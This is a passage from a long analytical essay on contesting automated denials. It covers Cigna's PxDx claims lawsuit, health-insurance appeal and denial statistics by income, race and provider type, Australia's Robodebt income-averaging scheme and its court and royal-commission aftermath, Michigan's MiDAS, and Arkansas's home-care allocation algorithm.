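Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") is a simpler system. According to Cigna, the software compares the diagnosis code and some other details of a claim with the company's coverage criteria for that procedure. It speeds up approval of claims that match and sends the rest to Cigna's doctors, who can sign off on a denial. The plaintiffs allege that the doctors signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna calls that figure inaccurate. Both sides set out their positions in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025).

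They disagree about whether an insurer can determine medical necessity from codes alone. For example, a policy might cover a blood test only for patients with one of two diseases. If a doctor suspects one of them but enters the code for the patient's symptom, fatigue, the software would flag the claim even though the test was justified. Cigna says that its doctors can and would reverse such a denial if someone sent them the missing information, and that its letters explain how to appeal, so its defence depends partly on someone appealing.

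In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let proceed the claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests and that it broke a California law requiring licensed physicians to decide medical necessity. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed that arguments over class certification run until March 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

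Cigna also objects that the proposed class includes members who never appealed, although many plans require members to appeal before suing. If the court accepts this objection, the fact that few members appeal will protect Cigna from the class action as well as from reversals. However, no patient could have obtained two million pages of evidence through an individual appeal.

According to *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, by the insurance broker NFP, a Senate committee report found that insurers' adoption of AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay. The statistics on who contests denials cannot be used to test that finding, because none of the datasets described below separates denials that software made or recommended from those that people made alone. The largest dataset on doctors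 and hospitals also excludes post-acute care.

### Why one source finds under 1% and another about half

Insurers on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million of the 451 million in-network claims they received in 2024, or 19%. KFF found that patients filed 262,982 internal appeals, contesting 0.3% of the denials. It reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its published counts give 63%. Based on those counts, appeals reversed about 97,000 denials, or roughly one in 875 of all denials.

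Patients took at least 5,881 cases to external review, about 4% of those in which the insurer had upheld its own decision. The government withholds any count below ten, so KFF could not calculate how many of these cases patients won. In a study of four states that publish decisions, external reviewers overturned almost half of the denials they considered. Many people do not know they have the right to external review. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% believed they had this right.

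The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, found a far higher rate. It analysed the answers of 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance, interviewed between July and October 2025. About a fifth said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. About half of this group contested the refusal.

Many of those who did not appeal thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted that they had the right to one, or did not know whom to contact. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reported a similar result from the foundation's 2023 survey. Among people who had not challenged a bill, more than half of those on low incomes and more than half of the younger adults either did not know their rights or did not know whom to contact.

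Nearly nine in ten people in the 2025 survey held the insurer responsible for the denial. In Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's terms, they had already named the injury and blamed someone, and those who dropped out did so before claiming, which here means contesting the denial. This pattern is partly because the survey could include only people who had noticed a denial. Delay and fear of debt put some people off contesting. Oscar, a man in his thirties who took part in a focus group, paid for laboratory tests himself because he was busy and worried about his credit record. Others said their provider had threatened to pass the unpaid bill to a debt collector while they waited for the insurer. Among people who contested a denied claim and had received an answer, more than 60% had waited at least a month.

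People who contested denials succeeded more often than many people assumed. Of those who contested a refusal of prior authorisation, 30% won approval for the care their doctor had recommended, and a quarter won approval for different care. Of those who contested a denied claim, a third had their bill reduced or cancelled.

KFF's 0.3% and the Commonwealth Fund's 50% differ mainly because they counted different things. KFF's denials include duplicates and coding errors that the patient may never hear about, while the survey counts only denials that people remembered. KFF counts only formal appeals to the insurer, but someone who phoned the insurer or asked the doctor to resubmit the claim could easily describe that as challenging the denial. The survey also includes refusals of prior authorisation, which KFF's data leave out.

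A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose insurers deny 1,000 claims, and clinics deal with 940 without involving the patient. The other 60 claims are billed to 60 different patients. Thirty of them protest, 27 by telephone or through their doctor and three by formal appeal. A survey of the patients would find that half contested the denial, while the insurers' records would show three appeals for 1,000 denials.

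Resubmissions widen the gap further because KFF's figures no longer count a denial once a clinic resubmits the claim and the insurer pays it. Doctors contest many denials this way. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) found that doctors resubmitted 32.4% of denied claims for services such as cancer screening. The table also includes the refusals of prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage that Potter cites.

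| Source | Denials counted | Contests counted | Contest rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, marketplace plans, 2024 | Claims still unpaid at the end | Formal internal appeals | 0.3% | 34–37% |
| Commonwealth Fund, private insurance, 2025 | Refusals that people recalled | Any challenge they reported | About 50% | 30–33% |
| Potter, Medicare Advantage, 2023 | Refusals of prior authorisation | Appeals | About 12% | Over 80% |
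| Hoagland and colleagues, preventive care, 2017–2020 | Claims denied at first | Resubmissions by doctors | 32.4% | – |

In Medicare Advantage, the appeal and reversal rates together imply that about a tenth of all refusals are reversed. Marketplace patients contest a much smaller share of refusals than Medicare Advantage patients, and they win less than half as often when they do. Contesting less should raise their success rate if people always contested their strongest cases first and insurers' errors were equally common everywhere. One likely reason it doesn't is that the two groups face different kinds of denial. A doctor can answer a refusal of prior authorisation with medical evidence, but no evidence will help if the plan excludes the service.

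### Income, race and education

Poorer patients receive more denials in the first place. Hoagland and colleagues studied 1.5 million privately insured patients who had preventive care, such as cholesterol tests, contraception and depression screening, between 2017 and 2020. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires insurers to cover many such services in full, so a denial is more suspect here than elsewhere, although a patient may have had a test too often or lost coverage. Insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households with incomes below $30,000 and 1.02% from those with $100,000 or more. After adjustment for location, insurer and type of service, the odds of a denial were 43% higher for the poorest group. Black (19%), Hispanic (16%) and Asian patients (54%) also had higher odds of a denial than white patients.

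Yaver (2024), in *Rationing by Inconvenience*, surveyed 1,340 American adults and found that less affluent patients were significantly less likely to appeal. *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, reports a difference of nine percentage points between people earning $25,000 and people earning $100,000.

Horný, Yu and Hoagland (2025), in *Claim Denials*, used insurers' records because surveys depend on memory. They followed 51,299 denied claims for preventive care and for "shoppable" services, which patients can plan and compare in advance. The claims dated from 2017 to 2019. All the patients were adults with private insurance, and most records included demographic information. The researchers treated a claim as contested if someone resubmitted it or had the insurer reprocess it, and then checked whether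 the patient's share of the cost fell.

Patients with household incomes below $50,000 were the least likely to have a denial contested, and their challenges were less successful, according to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*. Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* gives reversal rates of 48% for this group and 52% for families with more than $100,000. These are more likely shares of contested denials than of all denials, since doctors in the study of preventive care resubmitted only a third of denied claims. The four-point gap is small either way. A successful challenge saved patients $136 on average, about 40% of what they would have paid, so an hourly worker who took an unpaid afternoon off to make calls could lose much of the gain.

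Patients from minority groups were also less likely to have a denial contested, but these challenges succeeded more often than those for white patients. Even so, Black and Hispanic patients saved less on average. Health Exec reports at one point that they won less often, but the passage it quotes from the study contradicts this. The researchers suggest that some minority patients contested only denials that were "unequivocally wrong", or that barriers stopped them from contesting others. In Cook County, neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents likewise had few appeals and frequent wins.

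Like owners of cheaper homes in Cook County, low-income patients contested less often and won a smaller share of their challenges. Contesting only the clearest cases would have raised their success rate, so it cannot explain these results. The patients may have had weaker cases or less help presenting them.

Horný and colleagues found no association between a patient's education and whether a denial was contested or whether the challenge succeeded. This is surprising if contesting depends on the patient's ability to understand insurance rules. However, the records do not show who started each challenge. The researchers had expected it to be the patient, but came to realise that clinics often had a stronger motive, because collecting from one insurer is easier than collecting from many patients. If billing offices started most challenges, the clinic's staffing would matter much more than the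 patient's education. The study could not test this, or whether education made a difference among patients who contested for themselves.

Horný suggests that people on low incomes lack the flexibility at work to spend hours on the phone. He recommends that insurers accept challenges through an online form at any hour and that they all use the same billing codes, which would help clinics with few staff.

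### Hospitals and doctors with poorer patients

Contesting denials costs providers money too. In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) studied repeated denials and resubmissions between American physicians and insurers, and found that appeals cost roughly half the revenue in dispute. If that ratio held for every claim, a practice would lose money by pursuing any claim with less than an even chance of success. According to the University of Chicago's *When insurance companies haggle over Medicaid costs, patients pay price*, these disputes deter many doctors from seeing patients on Medicaid. Those patients then have fewer doctors to choose from, but no denial of their own to contest.

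Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, followed 234.2 million claims from 2019, worth $34.2 billion at Medicare's prices. The claims came from commercial insurers, Medicare Advantage plans and the private companies that manage Medicaid. A claim counted as contested if a further submission followed the first denial, and as won if the insurer eventually paid. They define the contest, win and overturn rates as in the Cook County tables but weight each claim by its price, so their overturn rates are shares of the money at stake rather than of the number of claims.

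The study compared safety-net providers, which treat many poor patients, with all others. Doctors counted as safety-net providers if they were in the top fifth by share of patients with both Medicare and Medicaid. Hospitals counted if they were in the top fifth on a standard measure of how many low-income patients they treat.

| Type of claim | Provider | Denied at first | Overturn rate | Still denied |
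|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional (doctors' services) | Safety-net | 13.6% | 46.2% | 7.3% |
| | Other | 9.2% | 51.3% | 4.5% |
| Inpatient hospital care | Safety-net | 18.3% | 64.0% | 6.6% |
| | Other | 14.7% | 70.7% | 4.3% |
| Outpatient hospital care | Safety-net | 13.3% | 57.8% | 5.6% |
| | Other | 12.9% | 50.9% | 6.3% |

Safety-net providers permanently lost a larger share of their money on professional and inpatient claims, and a smaller share on outpatient claims. A lower overturn rate may reflect fewer attempts to challenge denials, fewer successes or both.

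For doctors' services, most of the gap in final denial rates between safety-net doctors and others comes from initial denials. If safety-net doctors had the others' overturn rate but kept their own initial denial rate, their final denial rate would fall only from 7.3% to 6.6%. If they had the others' initial denial rate but kept their own overturn rate, it would fall to 4.9%, close to the others' 4.5%. For inpatient care, initial denials and overturn rates matter about equally. In Cook County, by contrast, most of the difference between rich and poor neighbourhoods came from how many owners filed appeals.

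Weinreb and Landon offer four explanations. First, safety-net providers may have fewer billing staff, and so make more coding mistakes and pursue fewer denials. The lost revenue would leave them with even less to spend on billing. Second, they may have less bargaining power. Contracts between providers and insurers set appeal deadlines, limits on where patients can be treated and exemptions from prior authorisation, and a hospital that an insurer can do without will get worse terms. Third, their patients' insurance may be more complicated, because people often move in and out of Medicaid, and those with both Medicaid and Medicare need two insurers to coordinate. Fourth, the providers may bill more aggressively or deliver more low-value care, in which case some of the extra denials would be justified.

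The data do not include the reasons for denials, so Weinreb and Landon cannot choose between these explanations. Differences in the mix of insurers explain little, since adjusting for them narrowed the gap in doctors' services somewhat and barely changed the hospital figures. The outpatient result is hard to reconcile with the first two explanations, because the same safety-net hospitals, presumably with the same billing offices and contracts, recovered a smaller share of denied inpatient money than other hospitals but a larger share of denied outpatient money. Perhaps more of their outpatient denials were simple errors that were easy to correct.

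The right policy depends on what causes the extra denials. If the cause is weak billing departments and poor contract terms, the denials create administrative work for everyone without preventing unnecessary treatment, and standard contract rules would help. If the cause is low-value care, helping providers contest the denials would undo some of the savings.

The size of a claim probably influences who pursues it. The totals in the study imply an average of about $100 for a professional claim, $330 for an outpatient claim and $9,400 for an inpatient claim, at Medicare's prices. An hour of a clerk's time can cost most of the value of a $100 claim, but only a small part of the cost of a hospital stay. Providers recovered the largest share of denied money on inpatient claims, which is consistent with this explanation, although inpatient denials may also be easier to overturn.

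Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 20.0% of inpatient spending, compared with 14.9% for commercial plans, and providers recovered less of the denied amount (58.5% against 72.8%). For doctors' services, Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 10.5% and commercial plans 7.8%. After resubmissions the shares were almost equal, at 4.1% and 4.2%, so the extra denials added paperwork but saved very little in the end.

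### How far patients and hospitals can be compared

Providers recovered between 46% and 71% of the money that insurers initially denied them, while patients with marketplace plans got about 0.1% of denials reversed through internal appeals. Much of this gap comes from how the figures are calculated, so it overstates the advantage organisations have over patients.

KFF counts denials after resubmissions, so its total excludes the claims that providers won. It compares patients' appeals only with the remaining denials, many of which are probably correct or for duplicate claims. A hospital's resubmission may just correct its own typing error, which takes less argument than persuading an insurer that the denial was a mistake. The data also differ in year and type of insurance, and Weinreb and Landon measure money, while KFF counts claims. No dataset tracks the same denials through both resubmissions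 and patients' appeals.

Hospitals still have some clear advantages over patients. They can spread the cost of billing staff over thousands of claims, as Galanter predicted, and they negotiate some of the rules for disputes in advance. They can also threaten to leave an insurer's network. Weinreb and Landon note that several large health systems have done so during contract disputes, citing high denial rates. A patient whose employer chooses the insurer cannot make a similar threat. State consumer assistance programmes and AI tools that draft appeals offer patients some of the help that a billing department gives a hospital.

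The safety-net comparison is relevant to the old disagreement over whether repeat playing or wealth explains who wins. All hospitals are repeat players, yet those with poorer patients did worse on inpatient claims. Experience with many disputes evidently did not give them equal results, so money, bargaining power or the patients' insurance must account for the difference.

Hospitals and patients are also often on the same side. Nathan, another focus group member, spent months contesting a refusal to pay for genetic tests during his wife's cancer treatment. He asked eight people the same question and got eight different answers. Her oncologist then sent further evidence at the couple's request, and the insurer agreed to cover part of the cost. A patient's chances can therefore depend on whether their clinic has staff to spare for preparing such evidence, and the clinics that poorer people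 use are less likely to have them.

But the interests of patients and providers diverge when the provider gives up. Horný and Hoagland point out that a provider who does not resubmit a claim may leave the patient to pay the bill or contest the denial alone. The insurer left some of the charge unpaid in 93% of the denied preventive claims, with a median of $385. Patients did not necessarily pay this, because doctors write off some bills, and contracts often forbid in-network providers from charging patients the balance.

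### Disclosures on prior authorisation in 2026

Until 2026, the federal marketplace data left out denied prior authorisation requests. A 2024 regulation required insurers on HealthCare.gov to publish certain prior authorisation figures on their own websites by 31 March 2026. KFF notes that the regulation prescribes no format, although the government has issued templates, so researchers comparing insurers may have to collect the figures from each insurer's website. When insurers apply to sell plans for 2027, they must also report to the government on claims they decided before treatment.

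These rules do not apply to employer plans, which cover most Americans under 65. The Affordable Care Act requires such plans to disclose data on denials as well, but the federal government has never put that requirement into effect. The government is also testing AI for prior authorisation decisions on specific services in traditional Medicare, in a trial called WISeR. KFF found little public information about the technology involved.

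## Welfare recipients and Australia's Robodebt scheme

Patients can sometimes rely on a clinic to argue with their insurer, but under Australia's Robodebt scheme, between 2015 and 2019, hundreds of thousands of people had to argue alone with a government department that said they owed it money. The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits service, used tax records to calculate that it had paid people too much, and demanded the money back. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, counts 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney is a law professor who heard welfare appeals as a part-time tribunal member for nearly 40 years and ruled against the scheme, so he took part in the events he describes. His lecture also draws on the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel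 evidence.

### How an average became a debt

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings every two weeks, and the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. The tax office, however, receives only a total from each employer, usually for the year. Robodebt converted that total into a debt in four steps:

1. The department took the person's annual pay from the tax records.
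2. It divided the total by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. It compared this average with the income the person had reported in each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, it recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the average, and claimed the difference.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their earnings for the year total A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume a benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

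| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to the average | – | A$60 |
| Alleged overpayment | – | A$540 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayment comes to A$7,020. The person reported every dollar correctly and owes nothing.

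Averaging gives the right answer only if pay was the same every fortnight, and Carney notes that the department's own data showed stable incomes for fewer than one in ten recipients. Where a tax record gave a job's dates, the department could spread the pay over that period instead, but casual workers' pay also varies within a job. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, social policy professor Peter Whiteford says he warned about the method in 2017 and could hardly believe at the time that the government was using it.

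The department had reason to know this before the scheme started. In 2014 it compared the two methods and found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings. That figure does not show how large the differences were, or that 95% of people owed nothing.

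From July 2015 staff used averages to calculate debts manually. In July 2016 an online system took over the comparison, the letters and the calculation. In early 2017, after heavy criticism, the department again required a member of staff to act before the system calculated an averaged debt, but the average was still the evidence for the debt. Carney writes that automation increased the number of debts raised from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at its peak.

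### Why the government wanted it

Department officials proposed Robodebt in 2014 to help the government find savings in the welfare budget. Ministers presented it as a crackdown on people who took more than they were due, but the Royal Commission heard that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule.

Before Robodebt, staff seldom averaged incomes, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Under Robodebt, the department used averaging for between 52% and 66% of the scheme's debts from 2017–18 to 2019–20. Officials nevertheless defended it as an established practice that they used only as a last resort, after recipients had had a chance to correct the figures. They also promoted it as a way to spare employers and other third parties from requests for records.

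A lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had advised in 2014 that an averaged debt might not be consistent with the legislation. The paper that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the legal position. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

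### Payslips from years before

Under welfare law, the department must prove that a debt exists before it can collect it. In practice, Robodebt shifted this burden to recipients, who received a letter about a discrepancy between their tax records and the income they had reported, and had to enter their pay for each fortnight online. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so a letter sent in 2016 could concern wages from five or six years earlier. Someone who had worked shifts at a restaurant that had since closed might have had no way to obtain the payslips. The department had legal powers to demand records from employers.

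Carney says the scheme was deliberately designed to make people use a website instead of speaking to an official, and that at one stage the notices intentionally left out any telephone number or email address. The website worked so badly that the department had to take on many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond to the department's letter, far more than the department had assumed in its budget. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department but never sent it. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some recipients could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, and the safeguards on file to exclude vulnerable people from the scheme often lapsed. Other recipients had moved house and never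 saw the letter.

Because recipients now carried the burden of proof, those who did not respond were given a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty and recover the money by cutting current benefits or taking tax refunds. It also passed some debts to private collectors, and from 2018 it could stop debtors from leaving the country. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

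Recipients also took a risk by complaining in public. In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about individual recipients in the media to counter criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. Unlike most one-shot players, people on benefits were exposed to reprisal because they depended on the department for their next payment.

### 545 tribunal cases

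A recipient who disputed a debt had to first ask the department for an internal review. After that she could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two tiers, and then to the Federal Court.

The Royal Commission identified 431 cases in which the tribunal rejected an averaged debt and 114 in which it accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Recipients won 79% of these 545 cases, which made up 0.07% of the 794,000 debts. The tribunal therefore overturned 0.05% of all debts, or about one in 1,800. Other counts differ slightly. Carney says that one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, and the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes the minister Bill Shorten as putting the government's losses at 424. The tribunal had not labelled these cases as robodebts, so the Commission's staff had to find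 them one by one.

The figures leave out everyone who persuaded the department itself, either by supplying payslips or through internal review. Many people did so, and from 2017 about 48% of those who received a first letter ended up with no debt. They had not necessarily contested a decision, because the department sent the letter before it had calculated anything, but they had done the work of proving that they owed nothing.

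A selection effect explains less of the high win rate here than it might in Cook County or in health insurance, because the legal flaw was in the method. An average alone could not prove a debt, so most people with averaged debts had the same winning argument as the 431. Some of them may still have been overpaid. Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit helped to end the scheme, received a demand for more than A$2,700, and the department later worked out that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Unless other evidence supported their debts, the 114 people who lost did so despite having a good argument, because some tribunal members accepted averaging while others rejected it.

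### Losing without changing anything

On 8 March 2017 Carney, sitting at the tribunal's first tier, ruled that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt. He made five such rulings that year. InDaily's *Legal foundation completely missing* (2023) reports that he also held that recipients had no duty to produce payslips to avoid a debt.

The recipient won each case, but the scheme continued. A first-tier ruling applied only to the case at hand and did not bind the department or other tribunal members, and the tribunal did not publish it. An appeal by the department to the second tier would have made the case and its outcome public, and a second defeat would have been much harder to ignore. Carney told the Royal Commission that, in his experience, the department quickly appealed rulings that threatened a major policy. It never appealed any of his Robodebt rulings, or any other ruling that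 found such a debt unenforceable.

Giving up the debts that the tribunal rejected had much the same effect as when Galanter's repeat players settle cases they expect to lose. The debts averaged about A$2,200, so if the 431 rejected debts were of typical size, the government gave up less than A$1 million of a total of A$1.75 billion. Recipients who won had no reason to appeal, and later recipients could not cite the rulings because they had no way of finding them.

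Evidence on whether officials planned this is mixed. Carney says the department deliberately avoided appeals that would have made the decisions public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) gives a less calculating explanation. The head of the appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read the March 2017 ruling, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. However, the Commission found that the ruling's significance must have been obvious to her from a summary of cases, and that the department's culture discouraged staff from asking whether the scheme was lawful. The Goulburn Post quotes a colleague's email warning that failing to appeal a decision cancelling a debt would open "Pandora's box". The branch head accepted that the department should have appealed if it disagreed.

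Whatever the reason, the department ignored the decisions. In the Commission's words, it "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". By May 2017 its chief lawyer had a list that included the March ruling, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. When a new head of department asked in 2018 whether another of Carney's decisions meant the department had made an error, the same lawyer told her it had not. That August an outside law firm sent draft advice on whether averaging was lawful to the Department of Social Services, which paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised. The minister never received it.

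Recipients could also turn to the Ombudsman, who could investigate without a lawsuit. In early 2017 the Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with a false explanation that officials had dealt with the concerns it raised. The Ombudsman's report relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and ministers then quoted the report to defend the scheme. Two years later, after pressure from the head of Human Services, the Ombudsman removed a section on legality from a follow-up report.

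Carney applied for another term at the tribunal in 2017 and did not get one, which he said came as a surprise.

### The test cases

A Federal Court challenge was much harder to keep quiet. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, supported two women who were willing to have the court decide whether averaging was lawful. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, filed her case on 4 February 2019. Five days later the department recalculated her debt, and it eventually dropped the claim. It could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide. The Commission found that the government wanted to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful, and that it used its powers to try to frustrate her attempt to get one.

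In March 2019 the government's lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning. They recommended an opinion from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, but the department took five months to prepare the request. Amato filed her case that June. The department had already taken her tax refund to pay the alleged debt, so cancelling the debt did not settle her claim for interest. In an opinion received on 24 September, the Solicitor-General concluded that averaging was unlawful. In October another barrister advised the department that it had no arguable defence against Amato.

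On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid. The declaration came two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. The Australian Government said in its 2023 response to the Royal Commission that most people caught by the scheme were targeted after early 2017. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

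Amato's argument was essentially the one Carney had accepted in 2017. She also had lawyers who looked beyond her own debt, which was too small to justify the cost of a Federal Court case. The Commission recommended that the government take this wider public role of lawyers into account when it funds legal aid and community legal centres. Trials that provide a lawyer or adviser to only some claimants give a better measure of how much legal help changes the outcome.

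### Refunds and two settlements

A law firm began a class action on the day the government announced its retreat from the scheme. The class action allowed people to benefit even if they had never contested their debts. The government refunded or cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. The government did not admit liability.

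The Royal Commission then obtained documents that the claimants had not seen, including the trail of legal advice. The claimants' lawyers successfully appealed against the first settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). On 23 June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. The refunds, cancelled debts and settlements total just over A$2.4 billion. People had received refunds whether or not they complained, but the new compensation went only to those who had registered. The 125,000 are about a quarter of the people Carney counts, though some of the others may not have been eligible.

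Payments still depended on further steps. Compensation can count as income and reduce a person's benefits, so the government proposed to exempt it from tax and income tests (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Parliament passed the law in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). In August, the company that financed the litigation went to the appeals court over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

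Michigan had already used a similar system on unemployed people. From 2013 to 2015 its unemployment agency looked for fraud with software called MiDAS, partly by spreading a claimant's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year. The agency sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and allowed ten days for a reply. If none came, the system could find the person guilty of fraud and impose a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. Because the agency reviewed the cases itself, this figure does not depend on who appealed, unlike the 90% alleged against UnitedHealth. Claimants sued in 2015, but the state argued for years about whether they had filed in time and whether they could claim damages at all. It agreed to pay US$20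 million in 2022, and a court gave final approval in January 2024.

### What changed after the Royal Commission

The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, in full or in principle. In its response, it also rejected former ministers' claims that they had stopped the scheme once they learned of the problems, calling the claims demonstrably false.

Several reforms make the department's old strategy harder. A new Administrative Review Tribunal has replaced the old one, and Carney reports that its adverse first-tier rulings can no longer be hidden from the public. A new panel can issue more authoritative rulings, and the tribunal's leaders must refer systemic problems to ministers or heads of department and publish the replies. A 2025 law requires officials to help the Ombudsman and gives the Ombudsman more access to their records. The Commission recommended that the benefits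 agency, now called Services Australia, not pursue a debt while the recipient is disputing it.

Reform of automated decisions themselves has gone more slowly. The Commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework that would give people a clear route to review, have departments explain their use of automation in plain language, and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government consulted on a framework in November 2024, but according to Carney it had proposed no legislation by December 2025, and its consultation paper left out the auditing body. Services Australia has published a statement on its use of automation and AI. Carney thinks the tribunal reforms work well for individual grievances but that appeals cannot fix a mass error, because the tribunal notices a systemic problem only if enough people appeal.

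Another welfare dispute shows that a government that loses in court can have the law changed to cure its mistake, which no individual recipient could do. For years Centrelink misallocated earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit periods, and in 2025 the Federal Court confirmed that this was unlawful. Parliament then passed a law that made the practice valid retrospectively for 2004 to 2020, except for Robodebt victims, and offered people affected by the misallocation up to A$600 each. Carney accepts that exact corrections were impossible, because most payslips did not show on which days people had earned the money.

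Some automated decisions still do not qualify for appeal. Australia uses an app and a points system to monitor whether unemployed people meet their job-search obligations, and it can suspend their payments if they miss one. Deloitte found that 194,670 of the 641,135 people with these obligations had a payment suspended in one quarter. Only about 50 people a quarter lose their benefit permanently. The tribunal can review only final decisions, and suspensions and penalty points do not count as final. Payments usually resume later with arrears, but the Ombudsman warned that even a short suspension can be catastrophic for someone who relies on the benefit for food and rent.

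## Disabled people in Arkansas, and what legal help changes

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. An assessor still visited and asked questions, but software converted the answers into hours and the assessor could not change the result. People who had kept their payslips could check the sums behind a Robodebt demand, but disabled people in Arkansas had nothing similar to check. The software contained mistakes that the state had not noticed. They came to light only because lawyers sued, and by then hundreds of people had lost care.

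### From a nurse's judgement to a flowchart

Medicaid in Arkansas pays for aides who help older and disabled people with tasks such as getting out of bed, washing and eating. For about 17 years, nurses set the hours at their discretion, according to Midpage (2017), a legal research service. The maximum was 48 hours a week for older people and 56 for younger disabled people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). In January 2016 the state merged the two groups into one programme, ARChoices, and began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups to set hours. ARChoices had 8,800 members by 2018.

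InterRAI, a nonprofit network of health researchers, designed the method, which Lecher (2018) describes in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The assessor typed in answers to a long list of questions, but only about 60 of them affected the result. The software scored those answers and followed a kind of flowchart to place the person in a category, and each category came with a fixed number of hours.

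Suppose, as a simplified example, that the flowchart asks whether someone scores at least 4 on a scale of how much help they need with eating. A person who scores 4 gets 45 hours of care a week, and a person who scores 3 gets 32. A one-point difference then changes their care by 13 hours a week, while a wrong answer to a question the chart never uses has no effect. In the real system, scoring 3 instead of 4 on any of a handful of items could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

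The algorithm set only the proportions between categories, and the state decided how many hours to allot. If one category gets twice as much care as another, the state could give them 32 and 16 hours a week, or 56 and 28. Someone whose answers and category are both correct can therefore receive too little care. Correcting the record would not help, because the shortfall comes from a budget decision.

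Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had received 56 hours of care a week. An aide came morning, midday and evening to get her out of bed, take her to the bathroom and make her meals. In 2016 an assessor entered her answers and told her she would get 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs began working out what she could do without, such as trips to church or a clean house.

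Bradley Ledgerwood also has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating, dressing and changing position. He is active in local politics and has served as an alderman in the small town of Cash, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). His mother had given up her job to look after him, and the state had paid his parents for 56 hours of care each week. When it cut his hours, the family lost income as well as care. Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman, also lost hours. Marshall, the federal judge in their case, described her as having Alzheimer's disease.

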